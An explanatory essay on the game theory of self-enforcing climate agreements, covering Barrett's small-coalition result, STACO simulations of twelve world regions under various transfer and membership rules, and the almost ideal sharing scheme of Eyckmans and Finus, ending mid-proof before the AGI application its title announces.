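# Transfers and the size of stable coalitions: results from climate models and what they imply for a joint AGI project

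## Why climate coalitions are small when members are alike

A climate agreement is a treaty under which countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions together. Each country pays for its own cuts, but every country benefits from a less damaged climate, whether or not it signed. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they call a country that enjoys it without contributing a free rider. A government can tax its people to pay for public goods, but nobody can tax governments. As the economist Scott Barrett notes in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an injured country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice but cannot make it appear there or bear a punishment. An agreement therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning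 that each member finds it worthwhile to stay.

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how many countries a self-enforcing climate agreement can keep as members. The countries that join form a coalition. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, report that the founding papers found that typically two or three countries will join unless they get some extra reward. Much of the later work is about whether payments between countries, called transfers, can raise that number. The answer depends on how the countries differ, and the reason is easiest to see by starting with identical countries.

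### The two-stage game

Most of this work uses one game, which economists borrowed from the study of price-fixing cartels. In the first stage, all countries decide simultaneously whether to join the coalition. In the second, they choose their abatement, meaning how far they reduce emissions below what they would otherwise be. Members choose the levels that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. Economists solve the game backwards. They first work out what every country would abate and earn under each possible coalition, then determine which coalitions would last if countries were free to join or leave.

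A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). If π is a country's payoff and S is the coalition, internal stability requires π(S) ≥ π(S without i) for every member i, and external stability requires π(S) ≥ π(S with j) for every outsider j. Finus and McGinty (2015) point out in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* that the two conditions together describe a Nash equilibrium in membership, in which no country can do better by changing its own decision while the others keep theirs. The right-hand side of the first inequality is the member's exit payoff, which is what it would get if it alone left and the remaining members stayed together, adjusting their abatement to the smaller membership.

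Climate cooperation also has what economists call a positive externality. When the coalition grows, outsiders benefit from the extra abatement without paying for any of it. This is why members are tempted to leave.

Two extremes serve as benchmarks. At one end nobody cooperates. At the other stands the grand coalition, the coalition of all countries, whose members take every country's benefit into account and so reach the highest total payoff possible. Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues (2015), in *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*, place any other coalition between the two with an indicator that runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the gap closed:

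(world payoff with the coalition − world payoff with no cooperation) ÷ (world payoff with the grand coalition − world payoff with no cooperation)

The same fraction can be calculated for abatement instead of payoff, and the two results may differ. The number of members is a poor substitute for either measure, because a large coalition may achieve little.

The game makes standard simplifying assumptions, which Finus (2008) sets out in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*. There is only one agreement, members cannot turn an applicant away, countries decide on membership once, and each government acts as a benevolent planner that knows all costs and benefits for certain. The game also assumes that countries that join keep their promises. Finus separates the temptation to stay out from the temptation to join and then cheat, and the game covers only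 the first, so its coalitions are small even though no member cheats.

### Three countries, however many there are

Barrett's FAO report contains a version simple enough to solve by hand. Take n identical countries. Each has the payoff

bQ − q²/2

where q is the country's own abatement, Q is the abatement of all countries together, and b is what one unit of abatement, made anywhere, is worth to each country. The cost term q²/2 makes each further unit dearer than the last: the marginal cost of abatement is simply q.

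An outsider gains b from one more unit and pays q for it, so it stops at q = b. In a coalition of size s, one more unit is worth b to each of the s members, so each of them goes on until q = sb. World abatement is then s × sb + (n − s) × b, or b(s² + n − s). Putting this into the payoff gives:

- each member: b²(n − s + s²/2)
- each outsider: b²(n − s + s² − 1/2)

A member that leaves turns into an outsider facing a coalition of s − 1. Replacing s by s − 1 in the outsider's formula gives its exit payoff, b²(n − 3s + s² + 3/2). Staying is at least as good as leaving when

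s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 0, or (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0.

This holds only for s between 1 and 3. The condition does not depend on the number of countries, n, so at most three countries stay in the coalition whether ten or two hundred share the atmosphere. External stability requires s ≥ 2. Coalitions of two and three are both stable, because the third country is indifferent between joining and staying out. By the usual convention, an indifferent country joins, so the stable coalition has three members.

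The limit is three members because, in any larger coalition, a country saves more by leaving than it loses. A leaver cuts its own abatement from sb to b. The s − 1 remaining members each cut theirs by b, because they no longer count the leaver's benefits. World abatement therefore falls by 2(s − 1)b, which loses the leaver benefits worth 2(s − 1)b², while it saves (s² − 1)b²/2 in abatement costs. The loss grows linearly with the size of the coalition and the saving grows with its square, and the two are equal at s = 3. The remaining members' cut punishes the leaver only mildly, but the threat is credible because cutting is in their own interest once the leaver has gone.

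With ten countries and b = 1 the numbers are these (Barrett's report has the same example in units 400 times as large):

| Coalition size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member's exit payoff | World total | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 9.5 | – | 95 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 112 | 4% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 143 | 12% |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 185 | 22% |
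| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 | 235 | 35% |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 | 500 | 100% |

In the grand coalition, each of the ten countries gets 50, more than five times what it gets when nobody cooperates. But a country could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine keep cooperating. The stable coalition of three closes only 12 percent of the payoff gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, and under 7 percent of the abatement gap. With n countries, a three-member coalition closes 12(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)²) of the payoff gap, a share that shrinks as n grows and is about 0.12 percent for a hundred countries.

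The seven outsiders each do better than the three members, with payoffs of 15.5 against 11.5. Every country therefore wants an agreement to exist but wants to stay out of it. Barrett concedes that it is not obvious how three of these identical countries would come to be the members.

### The founding papers

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) makes this split between members and outsiders a central concern. Governments kept signing environmental treaties, often with only some of the affected countries taking part. Earlier writers' models didn't predict this, because they treated the global environment as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country pollutes whatever the others do and no agreement forms. Looking back at their result in *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Carraro and Siniscalco describe the situation as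 a game of chicken, in which a country does better to contribute if too few others do and to hold back if enough others do. In equilibrium, some countries sign and others free ride, and the signatories are generally few.

Carraro and Siniscalco's 1993 paper also found that signatories could enlarge the coalition by paying others to join, using the gains from the larger membership. In the ten-country example, three members earning 11.5 each could offer a fourth country the 15.5 it now gets outside. The four would earn 56 in total, leaving the original three with 13.5 each after the payment. But any one of those three could then leave and collect 15.5. The larger coalition therefore holds only if the original members are bound to stay, and Carraro and Siniscalco say that expansion requires some form of commitment. With enough commitment, even cooperation by all countries is possible, but an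 agreement that depends on it is no longer fully self-enforcing.

Barrett (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* using two models. One resembles the game above. In the other, countries interact repeatedly, without end, and can punish a defector in later rounds, but only with punishments they would not prefer to bargain away when the time came. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation. The repeated game allows somewhat more cooperation in particular cases. In one numerical example in Barrett's FAO report, up to 67 countries could sustain full cooperation, provided they care about the future almost as much as the present. For more than 67, the repeated game does not identify an outcome.

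The figure of three depends on the formula. The FAO report lists the results under others. With a logarithmic cost function, two countries stay. If benefits diminish as total abatement grows and each unit costs the same, nobody signs. If benefits diminish and marginal costs rise, the stable coalition can be any size from zero to all n countries, depending on the parameters. In that last case, Barrett found that when n is large, many countries sign only if the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation is very small. He explains that one country's exit from a large group hardly changes what the others gain from abating, so they have little reason to abate less in response. The country that leaves also saves a lot if marginal costs rise steeply.

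This is Barrett's "paradox of cooperation", and for a long time its support came mostly from simulations. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) have since worked it out analytically in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*. Researchers disagree about how large the large coalitions can get. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that with quadratic benefits and costs no more than four countries ever sign, which is hard to reconcile with Barrett's claim that coalitions can be of "any size". The disagreement has limited bearing on what agreements achieve, because the coalitions in dispute are the ones with little to gain.

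The order of moves also matters in some versions of the model. In Barrett's 1994 model, signatories choose their abatement first and outsiders then respond. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) write in *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements* that papers commonly report larger stable coalitions under this order than when all countries move at once. The order doesn't matter in the worked example, because outsiders abate b whatever the members do.

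Grabisch and colleagues attribute the small coalitions entirely to the internal and external stability tests, which assume that the remaining members carry on after a country leaves. If the whole agreement collapsed instead, the payoff of a country that left in the ten-country example would fall from 50 to 9.5, so none would leave. The prediction of small coalitions therefore depends on a disputable assumption about behaviour. The assumption is still reasonable, because the nine remaining countries would earn 41.5 each by continuing and only 9.5 each if they abandoned the agreement.

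### Why identical members have nothing to trade

Transfers among its own members cannot make the four-country coalition stable. Each member gets 14 and could get 15.5 by leaving, so each is 1.5 short. Any payment that makes up one member's shortfall increases another's.

In Finus and McGinty's general form of the argument, a coalition's surplus is its joint payoff minus the sum of its members' exit payoffs, and transfers that sum to zero cannot change it. With s identical countries, the surplus is s times one member's gain from staying, which in the example is −b²s(s − 1)(s − 3)/2. With b = 1, that is +1 for two members, 0 for three, −6 for four and −315 for all ten. Because every member has the same gain or loss from staying, no member has a surplus that could cover another's deficit.

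When countries differ, some may gain from staying in a coalition while others would do better by leaving. A country that suffers badly from climate change and has few cheap ways to cut emissions may be much better off inside a coalition than outside it. Another may do most of the abating and get little in return. If the first country gains more by staying than the second loses, the first can pay the second enough to keep both in, and economists call such a coalition potentially internally stable. Lessmann and colleagues credit Barrett with stressing, in later work, that differences between countries complement transfers.

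### What numerical models add

How much countries differ is an empirical question that algebra does little to answer. Researchers who solve their models by hand usually have to assume identical countries or a few types, and Lessmann and colleagues observe that the degree of difference then often remains a conceptual assumption. They see numerical models as valuable specifically when the result depends on regional differences in costs and benefits, on orders of magnitude, or on how outsiders react to what the coalition does.

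The usual tool is an integrated assessment model, which joins a simplified world economy to a simplified climate. *New Roads to International Environmental Agreements* (Eyckmans and Finus 2003) uses one with six world regions. Each region produces output and emits carbon, the carbon accumulates and raises the temperature, and the warming destroys part of later output. Regions choose how much to invest and how much to abate over 35 decades. A computer solves for these choices under every possible grouping of the regions. There are 203 groupings because the model allows several coalitions to exist at once. Each solution gives every region a payoff, and the stability tests applied to these payoffs are the same as in the algebra.

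Two results that are easy to prove for identical countries are not guaranteed here and have to be checked. Eyckmans and Finus found that outsiders always benefited when others merged into a larger coalition (a positive externality). They also found that the merging regions always gained in total (superadditivity), although a particular region among them could lose. Outsiders may respond to a coalition's cuts by emitting more, which is called leakage, and enough leakage could cancel the merging regions' gain. The hand-worked example has no leakage, because its outsiders abate b whatever the coalition does.

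These models have drawn plenty of criticism for their parameter values and their crude representation of the climate. Finus does not dispute it, but he argues that economists must simulate most of the interesting coalition models anyway because they cannot solve them by hand, and that numbers estimated from evidence are better than invented ones. He would still draw mainly qualitative conclusions from the results, and those "always with a grain of salt".

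## STACO with conventional sharing rules: twelve regions, small coalitions

Researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands and their co-authors built the Stability of Coalitions model (STACO) to simulate the two-stage game with estimated costs and benefits. It divides the world into twelve regions: the USA, Japan, the European Union (its 15 members as of 1995), other rich countries, Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, energy exporters, China, India, the "dynamic Asian economies" such as South Korea and Thailand, Brazil, and the rest of the world. These regions can form 4,083 coalitions of two or more members, few enough for a computer to test every one.

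The horizon is a hundred years from 2010. Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, write region i's payoff over that century as

πᵢ = γᵢ b Q − (αᵢ qᵢ³/3 + βᵢ qᵢ²/2)

Here Q is world abatement and qᵢ is the region's own. The parameter b is the global value of abating one more ton of carbon, discounted at 2 percent a year, and γᵢ is the region's share of that value. The bracket is the region's abatement cost, and αᵢ and βᵢ set how fast it rises. Benefits are linear in abatement and costs are cubic. As in the ten-country example, an outsider abates the same amount whatever the coalition does, because benefits are linear. A member abates until its last ton costs b times the combined benefit shares of all members.

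The regions differ widely in their benefits and costs. The EU receives 23.6 percent of the global benefits of abatement, the USA 22.6 percent and Japan 17.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for China, 5.0 percent for India and 1.5 percent for Brazil. Abatement is cheapest in China, the USA and India, and most expensive in Brazil and Japan. The USA is therefore the only one of the three largest beneficiaries that can also cut emissions cheaply.

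STACO results use one of two damage estimates, which produce very different dollar figures. The original calculations set b at $37.4 per ton of carbon. Finus and colleagues raised it to $77 after newer estimates of climate damage appeared. The grand coalition totals in Finus's 2008 review match those of the original calculations, which shows that the review's results use the lower value.

STACO is simpler than the six-region model of Eyckmans and Finus in that it holds each region's abatement constant over the century. It treats "the rest of the world" as a single decision-maker. Finus expects grouping countries into regions like this to overstate how much cooperation is possible.

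### Without transfers, no coalition at all

Under the lower damage estimate, the grand coalition would cut emissions by 21.4 percent and leave the world 6,031 billion dollars better off than if nobody abated. Without cooperation, regions acting for themselves cut emissions by 4.6 percent and gain 1,960 billion dollars, about a third as much. Yet when members cannot refuse newcomers and make no transfers, none of the 4,083 possible coalitions is stable. Three identical countries could form a stable coalition, but no two of these twelve differing regions can.

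For example, a coalition of the EU and China is unstable. On its own, the EU abates until the last ton costs it $8.8 (37.4 × 0.236), and China stops at $2.3. Together, they both continue to $11.1. This is a modest increase for the EU but almost a fivefold increase for China, which can cut emissions a lot at those prices. China makes most of the extra cuts while the EU gets most of the extra benefit, so China leaves. Regions with similar costs and benefits avoid this problem, but then another region that gains a lot from their cuts wants to join, so their coalition is unstable too.

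Using STACO, Van Ierland, Finus and Dellink (2003) found in *Stability of Climate Coalitions in a Cartel Formation Game* that stable coalitions emerged if the benefits of abatement were high enough, but that they improved only marginally on no cooperation. The two 2008 papers find no stable coalition at either damage estimate.

### Six ways of sharing the gain

Transfers can undo the lopsided split between the EU and China. The conventional sharing rules that economists tried in STACO all have the same form. A member of coalition S receives

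its payoff with no cooperation + λᵢ × (S's joint payoff − what its members would get in total with no cooperation)

The rules differ only in the weights λᵢ, which are zero or more and add up to one. The bracket is the coalition's gain over no cooperation. The surplus defined earlier subtracts exit payoffs instead of no-cooperation payoffs, so a coalition can have a large gain and a deficit at once. Under any of these rules, every member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated, so China always recovers its costs.

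Finus compares six sets of weights under open membership, at $37.4 per ton. The last column gives the results as shares of the gap closed.

| Members share the gain in proportion to | Stable coalition | World abatement | World welfare, $ billion | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No cooperation) | – | 4.6% | 1,960 | 0% |
| Emissions | USA, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 8.6% | 3,418 | 36% |
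| GDP | EU, China | 7.3% | 2,942 | 24% |
| Equal shares | Eastern Europe, China, India | 5.9% | 2,499 | 13% |
| Ability to pay (the inverse of GDP per head) | China, India | 5.5% | 2,334 | 9% |
| Population | Energy exporters, China | 5.2% | 2,190 | 6% |
| Inverse of emissions | China, Brazil | 4.8% | 2,059 | 2% |
| Inverse of emissions | Eastern Europe, Brazil | 4.6% | 1,981 | 0.5% |
| (Grand coalition, not stable) | All twelve regions | 21.4% | 6,031 | 100% |

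No sharing rule produces a stable coalition of more than four regions. Which regions join matters much more than how many do. The four-region coalition that is stable under the emissions rule achieves more than a coalition of all the industrialised regions would (3,140 billion), and the industrialised coalition isn't stable. A coalition of just the EU and China achieves more than the three-region coalition that is stable under equal shares.

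Much of this evidence goes back to Weikard, Finus and Altamirano-Cabrera (2004), in *The Impact of Surplus Sharing on the Stability of International Climate Coalitions*. They too found only small stable coalitions under every rule, with sharing by emissions the most successful. They found that the regions that join have low abatement costs, which makes them valuable to any coalition, or the largest claims under the rule in force. China has low abatement costs and appears in all but one of the coalitions above. Brazil emits the least of the twelve regions, so it has the largest claim when the weights are inverse to emissions, and it joins only under that rule.

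Doubling the damage estimate changes the dollar amounts but almost nothing else. Finus and colleagues tested four of the rules at $77 per ton and found the same coalitions stable. For example, the EU and China still form a stable coalition under the GDP rule, as do the energy exporters and China under the population rule. World welfare triples to $18,838 billion in the grand coalition and is now $6,460 billion without cooperation. The shares of the gap between these two levels that the stable coalitions close stay within half a percentage point of those in the table.

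### Why the fairness-based rules did worse

Finus calls sharing by emissions or GDP "pragmatic" and links the other rules to ideas of equity. Only the pragmatic rules kept rich and poor regions in the same coalition. He attributes this to the large payments that the fairness-based rules require from industrialised regions, which then have no reason to take part. This explanation is incomplete, because the formula already guarantees those regions as much as they would get with no cooperation. They leave because they can get even more outside the coalition.

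Suppose a member leaves and the others carry on. The leaver goes back to the abatement it would have done with no cooperation, and on top of its no-cooperation payoff it enjoys the extra abatement that the remaining members still make. It therefore stays only if

λᵢ × the coalition's gain ≥ γᵢ b × the extra abatement of the remaining members

The regions that need the biggest weights λᵢ are thus those with the biggest benefit shares γᵢ. Free riding is worth most to the regions that climate change hurts most. Set the benefit shares beside the weights that Finus and colleagues list for the grand coalition (all in percent):

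| Region | Share of benefits | Weight by GDP | Weight by population | Weight by ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 23.6 | 29.2 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| USA | 22.6 | 27.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Japan | 17.3 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| China | 6.2 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| India | 5.0 | 1.4 | 17.8 | 37.0 |

The GDP weights are close to the benefit shares because STACO assigns most of the benefits to rich regions. The population and ability-to-pay weights favor poorer regions. Sharing by emissions suits the USA, which has a fifth of the world's emissions and over a fifth of the benefits. It suits the EU and Japan less well because they emit little relative to their benefits, and neither is in the coalition under that rule.

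The published totals are detailed enough to try this out on that coalition of the USA, Eastern Europe, the energy exporters and China:

1. When it forms, world welfare rises by 1,458 billion dollars and abatement by 4 percent of emissions, about 48 billion tons of carbon.
2. The eight outsiders have 66.9 percent of the world's benefits. At $37.4 per ton, the extra abatement is worth some 1,200 billion to them, and they pay nothing for it. The four members are left with a gain of about 260 billion (rounding in the published figures could shift this by 30 billion either way).
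3. If they share by emissions, the USA's weight is 37 percent and it gets nearly 100 billion.
4. If they share by population instead, its weight is 9 percent and it gets about 24 billion.
5. If the USA left, the others would still cooperate. The extra abatement of China and the energy exporters alone would be worth more than 50 billion to it.

So the USA leaves under the population rule, even though it is better off with the agreement than with none. The second step also shows that the coalition has little to share, because more than four-fifths of what it achieves goes to regions outside it.

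Every coalition of two is internally stable under all of these rules. If either member leaves, cooperation ends, so its exit payoff is its no-cooperation payoff, and the formula never gives it less than that. Neither the EU nor China, for example, would gain by leaving a coalition of the two, even if they shared by population. Such a pair is unstable only if a third region wants to join, which open membership allows. If the larger coalition then gives some member less than its exit payoff, that member leaves. The population rule makes this likely because it attracts populous regions with large claims and leaves less for the regions whose exit payoffs are high.

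### The case for the fairer rules

Sharing by GDP is still hard to defend as fair. Finus and colleagues concede that developing countries would find it hard to accept, since it more or less preserves the existing distribution of wealth and fits badly with the 1992 UN climate convention, which ties climate policy to development assistance. They think the population rule has the strongest ethical claim, because it counts every person equally and needs no further argument about aid. The case for the ability-to-pay rule is that rich countries built part of their wealth on the emissions now in the atmosphere, so countries that industrialised late can reasonably ask for more of the gain. Weighting by the inverse of emissions is justified by the same historical responsibility, though STACO bases the weights on projected 2010 emissions, not past ones. Equal shares are less impartial than they sound,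 because they treat regions as different as Brazil and China alike.

Even the population rule redistributes less than its name suggests, because it divides only the gain from cooperation. Each region first gets its no-cooperation payoff, which already reflects the inequality between regions. Under the GDP rule, money still flows from rich regions to poor ones, because the coalition has to compensate a region like China for its abatement before dividing the gain.

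A population rule that closes 6 percent of the gap leaves poor countries facing nearly all the damage they would face without cooperation. STACO cannot settle the moral question of whether to fault the rule or the governments that would not cooperate under it. The stability result assumes that governments care only about their own material costs and benefits, and Finus says his conclusion depends crucially on this assumption. He reviews small theoretical models in which the grand coalition becomes stable if countries dislike inequality enough, but the countries in those models are identical, and nobody has measured how strongly real countries dislike inequality.

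In the one survey he cites, researchers asked 1,695 people working on climate policy in governments and international organisations about principles of equity, and 230 answered. Respondents generally considered equity important but, discouragingly, tended to favour whichever principle required relatively little of their own country.

### Letting members vote on newcomers

If unwanted newcomers break up coalitions, members might do better by keeping them out. Nearly every environmental treaty is open to all, but NATO, the EU and the World Trade Organization admit new members only with the consent of existing ones. Finus and colleagues therefore ran STACO with two further membership rules. One lets an outsider join only if a majority of members would gain from its entry, and the other only if all of them would. Any coalition that is stable under open membership remains stable under these rules,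 and others may become stable too.

Without transfers, a majority vote adds one coalition: the former Soviet Union, Brazil and the rest of the world. Unanimity adds two more, China with the energy exporters and China with the dynamic Asian economies. China and the energy exporters can work together because both benefit little from abatement and neither pushes the other to do much. A region such as the EU would want to join them, but its large benefit share would raise the common target and China would have to do most of the abatement, so China votes against admitting it. The three coalitions close between 4 and 6 percent of the gap, less than under almost every transfer rule.

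Once members make transfers, voting on entry to a single coalition has little effect on which coalitions are stable. Under the GDP, population and equal-share rules, the list of stable coalitions doesn't change. Under ability to pay, it grows by three pairs, made up of the other rich countries with the USA, the EU or Japan. Each pair achieves less abatement than the coalition of China and India, which was already stable.

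Voting on membership makes more difference when several coalitions can exist side by side. With GDP sharing and majority voting, the best stable arrangement has four coalitions: the USA with the dynamic Asian economies and Brazil; Japan with Eastern Europe; the EU with China; and the other rich countries with the energy exporters. Together they close 33 percent of the gap, against 24 percent for the EU and China alone. Finus and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that squeezing every country into one "climate boat" is the best strategy. They acknowledge that the comparison with NATO and the World Trade Organisation is limited, because those bodies can withhold their benefits from outsiders, while a country turned away from a climate coalition still benefits from the better climate.

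In another set of STACO runs in Finus's review, members also choose the target. Each proposes an equal percentage cut for everyone, the coalition adopts the median or the lowest proposal, and members may trade emission permits. The targets are lower than the efficient ones, but more regions stay. Under the median proposal, a coalition of the USA, the EU, China and India is stable and closes 38 percent of the gap. However, it is the best of five internally stable coalitions, and the game gives no reason to expect it rather than one of the others. On average, the fully stable coalitions close 30 percent of the gap under the lowest proposal and 26 percent under the median.

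Permits are a form of transfer, since a region with permits to spare can sell them. But unlike the sharing formula, a permit allocation doesn't guarantee each member its no-cooperation payoff. *Permit trading and stability of international climate agreements*, by Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus, used STACO to compare two pragmatic ways of allocating permits with five equitable ones. No coalition was stable under any of the equitable allocations.

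### The same formula in a later version of the model

STACO has since gained new cost curves, growing economies and a different list of regions. *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) uses this third version to test the formula again, with weights meant to reflect bargaining power instead of fairness. It tries equal weights and five others: GDP, abatement, abatement costs, patience (a region that discounts the future less can hold out for longer), and the inverse of a region's benefits, on the theory that a less vulnerable region can demand more.

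Stable coalitions again had two to four members. GDP weights did best of the six sets, none of which used sharing by emissions. They stabilised a coalition of the USA, China, Brazil and the high-income Asian economies, which closes 23 percent of the gap. Weights inverse to benefits did worst because they give the least to the regions with the most to gain from free riding. The best coalition they could stabilise, China and Brazil, closes about 2 percent of the gap.

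Regions would disagree about which sharing rule to use. The USA earns 4,127 billion dollars as a member of the GDP-weighted coalition, more than the 3,508 billion it gets with no cooperation. But under equal weights, China, India and Brazil could form a stable coalition without the USA, which would then earn 4,358 billion as an outsider. The world as a whole would lose over 5,500 billion by switching from GDP weights to equal weights.

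In the same model, a coalition of Europe, China, India and the rest of the world closes 36 percent of the gap, but Yu and colleagues could stabilise it only by first guaranteeing every member the payoff it would get by leaving.

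## The almost ideal sharing scheme

The guarantee Yu and colleagues used is the starting point of a general theory of how a coalition should divide its payoff. Eyckmans and Finus (2004), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, worked backwards from the stability test to the rule that a coalition should first give every member its exit payoff and then bargain only over what remains.

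Eyckmans and Finus (2009) revised the paper under the same title, and Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012) developed it further in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules*. The proofs cover every situation in which a single coalition forms and its actions affect those who stay out, including cartels and customs unions. They do not depend on any climate model, and they allow the participants to differ in any way.

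### The rule

With π(S) for the joint payoff of coalition S and πᵢ(S without i) for the exit payoff of member i, the surplus defined earlier is

σ(S) = π(S) − Σ πᵢ(S without i)

where the sum runs over all members. Under the almost ideal sharing scheme, member i receives

vᵢ(S) = πᵢ(S without i) + λᵢ σ(S)

The weights λᵢ are again zero or more and add up to one. Outsiders keep what they earn on their own. Each set of weights gives a different sharing rule, and the scheme is the class of all these rules. A coalition is potentially internally stable if σ(S) is zero or more. If σ(S) is negative, the formula divides a deficit, and at least one member gets less than it would by leaving.

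The coalition can calculate each member's exit payoff before it agrees on a sharing rule. A country that leaves earns an outsider's payoff, which depends on how much the others abate, not on how they divide money among themselves. The theory assumes that countries can transfer payoffs to each other without loss, so a dollar one member gives up is worth a dollar to the member that receives it.

Eyckmans and Finus read the formula as a version of the Nash bargaining solution, in which each party gets what it would have if talks failed, plus a share of the gain from agreeing. If failure means no cooperation, the solution gives the formula that economists tried in STACO. In the new scheme, failure means only that one country leaves, so a member's fallback payoff depends on the coalition. With positive externalities, that payoff rises as the coalition grows. The two formulas coincide for a coalition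 of two, since one exit ends all cooperation, but differ for coalitions of three or more.

### A four-country example

The 2009 paper illustrates the scheme with invented payoffs for four countries, a, b, c and d. Each country gets zero when nobody cooperates, and together they get 17⅔ when all four do. The share of this gap that a coalition closes is therefore the four countries' total payoff under that coalition, divided by 17⅔.

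| Coalition | Joint payoff | Outsiders get | Sum of exit payoffs | Surplus | World total | Stable under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | c 1, d 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | no |
| a, c | 1 | b 2⅓, d 3⅓ | 0 | 1 | 6⅔ | no |
| a, d | 2⅓ | b 1, c 2 | 0 | 2⅓ | 5⅓ | yes |
| b, c | 3 | a 3⅓, d 1 | 0 | 3 | 7⅓ | no |
| b, d | 1 | a 3⅓, c 2 | 0 | 1 | 6⅓ | yes |
| c, d | 1 | a 1, b 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 | yes |
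| a, b, c | 9 | d 4⅓ | 6⅔ | 2⅓ | 13⅓ | yes |
| a, b, d | 5⅓ | c 3 | 5⅓ | 0 | 8⅓ | yes |
| a, c, d | 5⅓ | b 7 | 6⅓ | −1 | 12⅓ | no |
| b, c, d | 8 | a 4⅓ | 9 | −1 | 12⅓ | no |
| All four | 17⅔ | – | 18⅔ | −1 | 17⅔ | no |

Take the coalition of a, b and c, which earns 9. If a left, b and c would carry on as a pair, and the table shows that a would then get 3⅓. In the same way, b's exit payoff is 2⅓ (its payoff when a and c cooperate) and c's is 1. These add up to 6⅔ and leave a surplus of 2⅓. With equal weights each member gets a third of the surplus, or 7/9, on top of its exit payoff:

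| Sharing rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Exit payoff) | 3⅓ | 2⅓ | 1 |
| Almost ideal scheme, equal weights | 4 1/9 | 3 1/9 | 1 7/9 |
| Conventional formula, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

The Shapley value pays each member the average of what it adds to the joint payoff, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. Member a gets only 2⅓ under this rule, so it leaves. Its share is low because b and c can earn 3 without it, while neither of the other pairs can earn more than 1, which makes a's contribution the smallest of the three. But the cooperation between b and c also makes it very profitable for a to stay outside. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* (Colmer, 2011) credits McGinty with the point that rules that reward contribution can send money in the wrong direction and break up a coalition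 that could have held.

Game theorists designed the Shapley value for games in which a coalition's payoff doesn't depend on what outsiders do and nobody benefits from staying out. In the four-country game, neither the Shapley value nor the conventional formula with equal weights stabilises any coalition. Eyckmans and Finus also tried the conventional formula with weights in the ratio 1:2:3:4, which stabilises the coalition of c and d and closes 45 percent of the gap. The nucleolus, a rule that makes the most dissatisfied group of members as satisfied as possible, stabilises the coalition of a and d and closes 30 percent. The almost ideal scheme stabilises the coalition of a, b and c and closes 75.5 percent.

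### Why the scheme works

If a coalition's surplus is zero or more, the formula pays every member its exit payoff plus a non-negative share of the surplus, so nobody gains by leaving. If the surplus is negative, the exit payoffs add up to more than the coalition has, so any division gives at least one member less than its exit payoff. Therefore, if any sharing rule can make a coalition internally stable, this scheme does too.

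Conversely, any division that keeps all members in pays each of them its exit payoff plus part of the surplus, so it belongs to the scheme for some set of weights. A conventional rule can therefore keep all members in by chance. In the coalition of a, b and c, such a rule works if it gives a at least 37 percent of the total, b at least 26 percent and c at least 11 percent.

The formula also determines when an outsider gains by joining. Suppose outsider j considers joining coalition S. It currently earns πⱼ(S), which would be its exit payoff if it joined. As a member, it would get that amount plus λⱼ times the enlarged coalition's surplus, so it would gain only if that surplus were positive.

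Conventional rules lack this property. Under the Shapley value, *a* would join the coalition of *c* and *d* because its payoff would rise from 1 to 2. But the three together have a deficit, and both *c* and *d* would then do better by leaving. Pairs of regions in STACO broke up for the same reason.

The scheme therefore always produces a stable coalition. If no countries cooperate at first, either none wants to team up with another, and the situation is already stable, or one does, and the resulting pair has a surplus and is internally stable. If an outsider wants to join the pair, the coalition of three has a surplus too. Countries keep joining until no outsider wants to join or none are left. A stable coalition of at least two members exists whenever some pair has a surplus of zero or more. Superadditivity guarantees such a pair, because a pair's exit payoffs are what the two would earn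 with no cooperation.

The weights do not affect which coalitions are stable. Internal stability depends on the sign of the coalition's own surplus, and external stability depends on the sign of the surplus after one more country joins. Neither surplus depends on the weights. Sharing the surplus by population would therefore stabilise the same coalitions as sharing it by GDP, whereas under the conventional formula the choice between the two mattered a great deal.

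Eyckmans and Finus allow weights of zero, but their argument holds only if the weights are positive. If a's weight in the coalition of a, b and c were zero, a would gain nothing by joining b and c, so the pair of b and c would also count as stable.

### The best coalition that payments can hold

The result that gives the scheme its name concerns games with positive externalities. Of all the coalitions with a surplus of zero or more, take the one with the highest world total and call it S\*. The scheme makes S\* internally stable. Eyckmans and Finus showed in 2004 that it is externally stable too:

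1. Suppose some outsider j would gain by joining S\*. The enlarged coalition must then have a surplus.
2. By superadditivity, the enlarged coalition earns at least as much as S\* and j earned apart.
3. Because externalities are positive, the remaining outsiders do not lose.
4. The enlarged coalition therefore has a world total at least as high as that of S\*. Ties aside, this contradicts the choice of S\* as the best coalition with a surplus.

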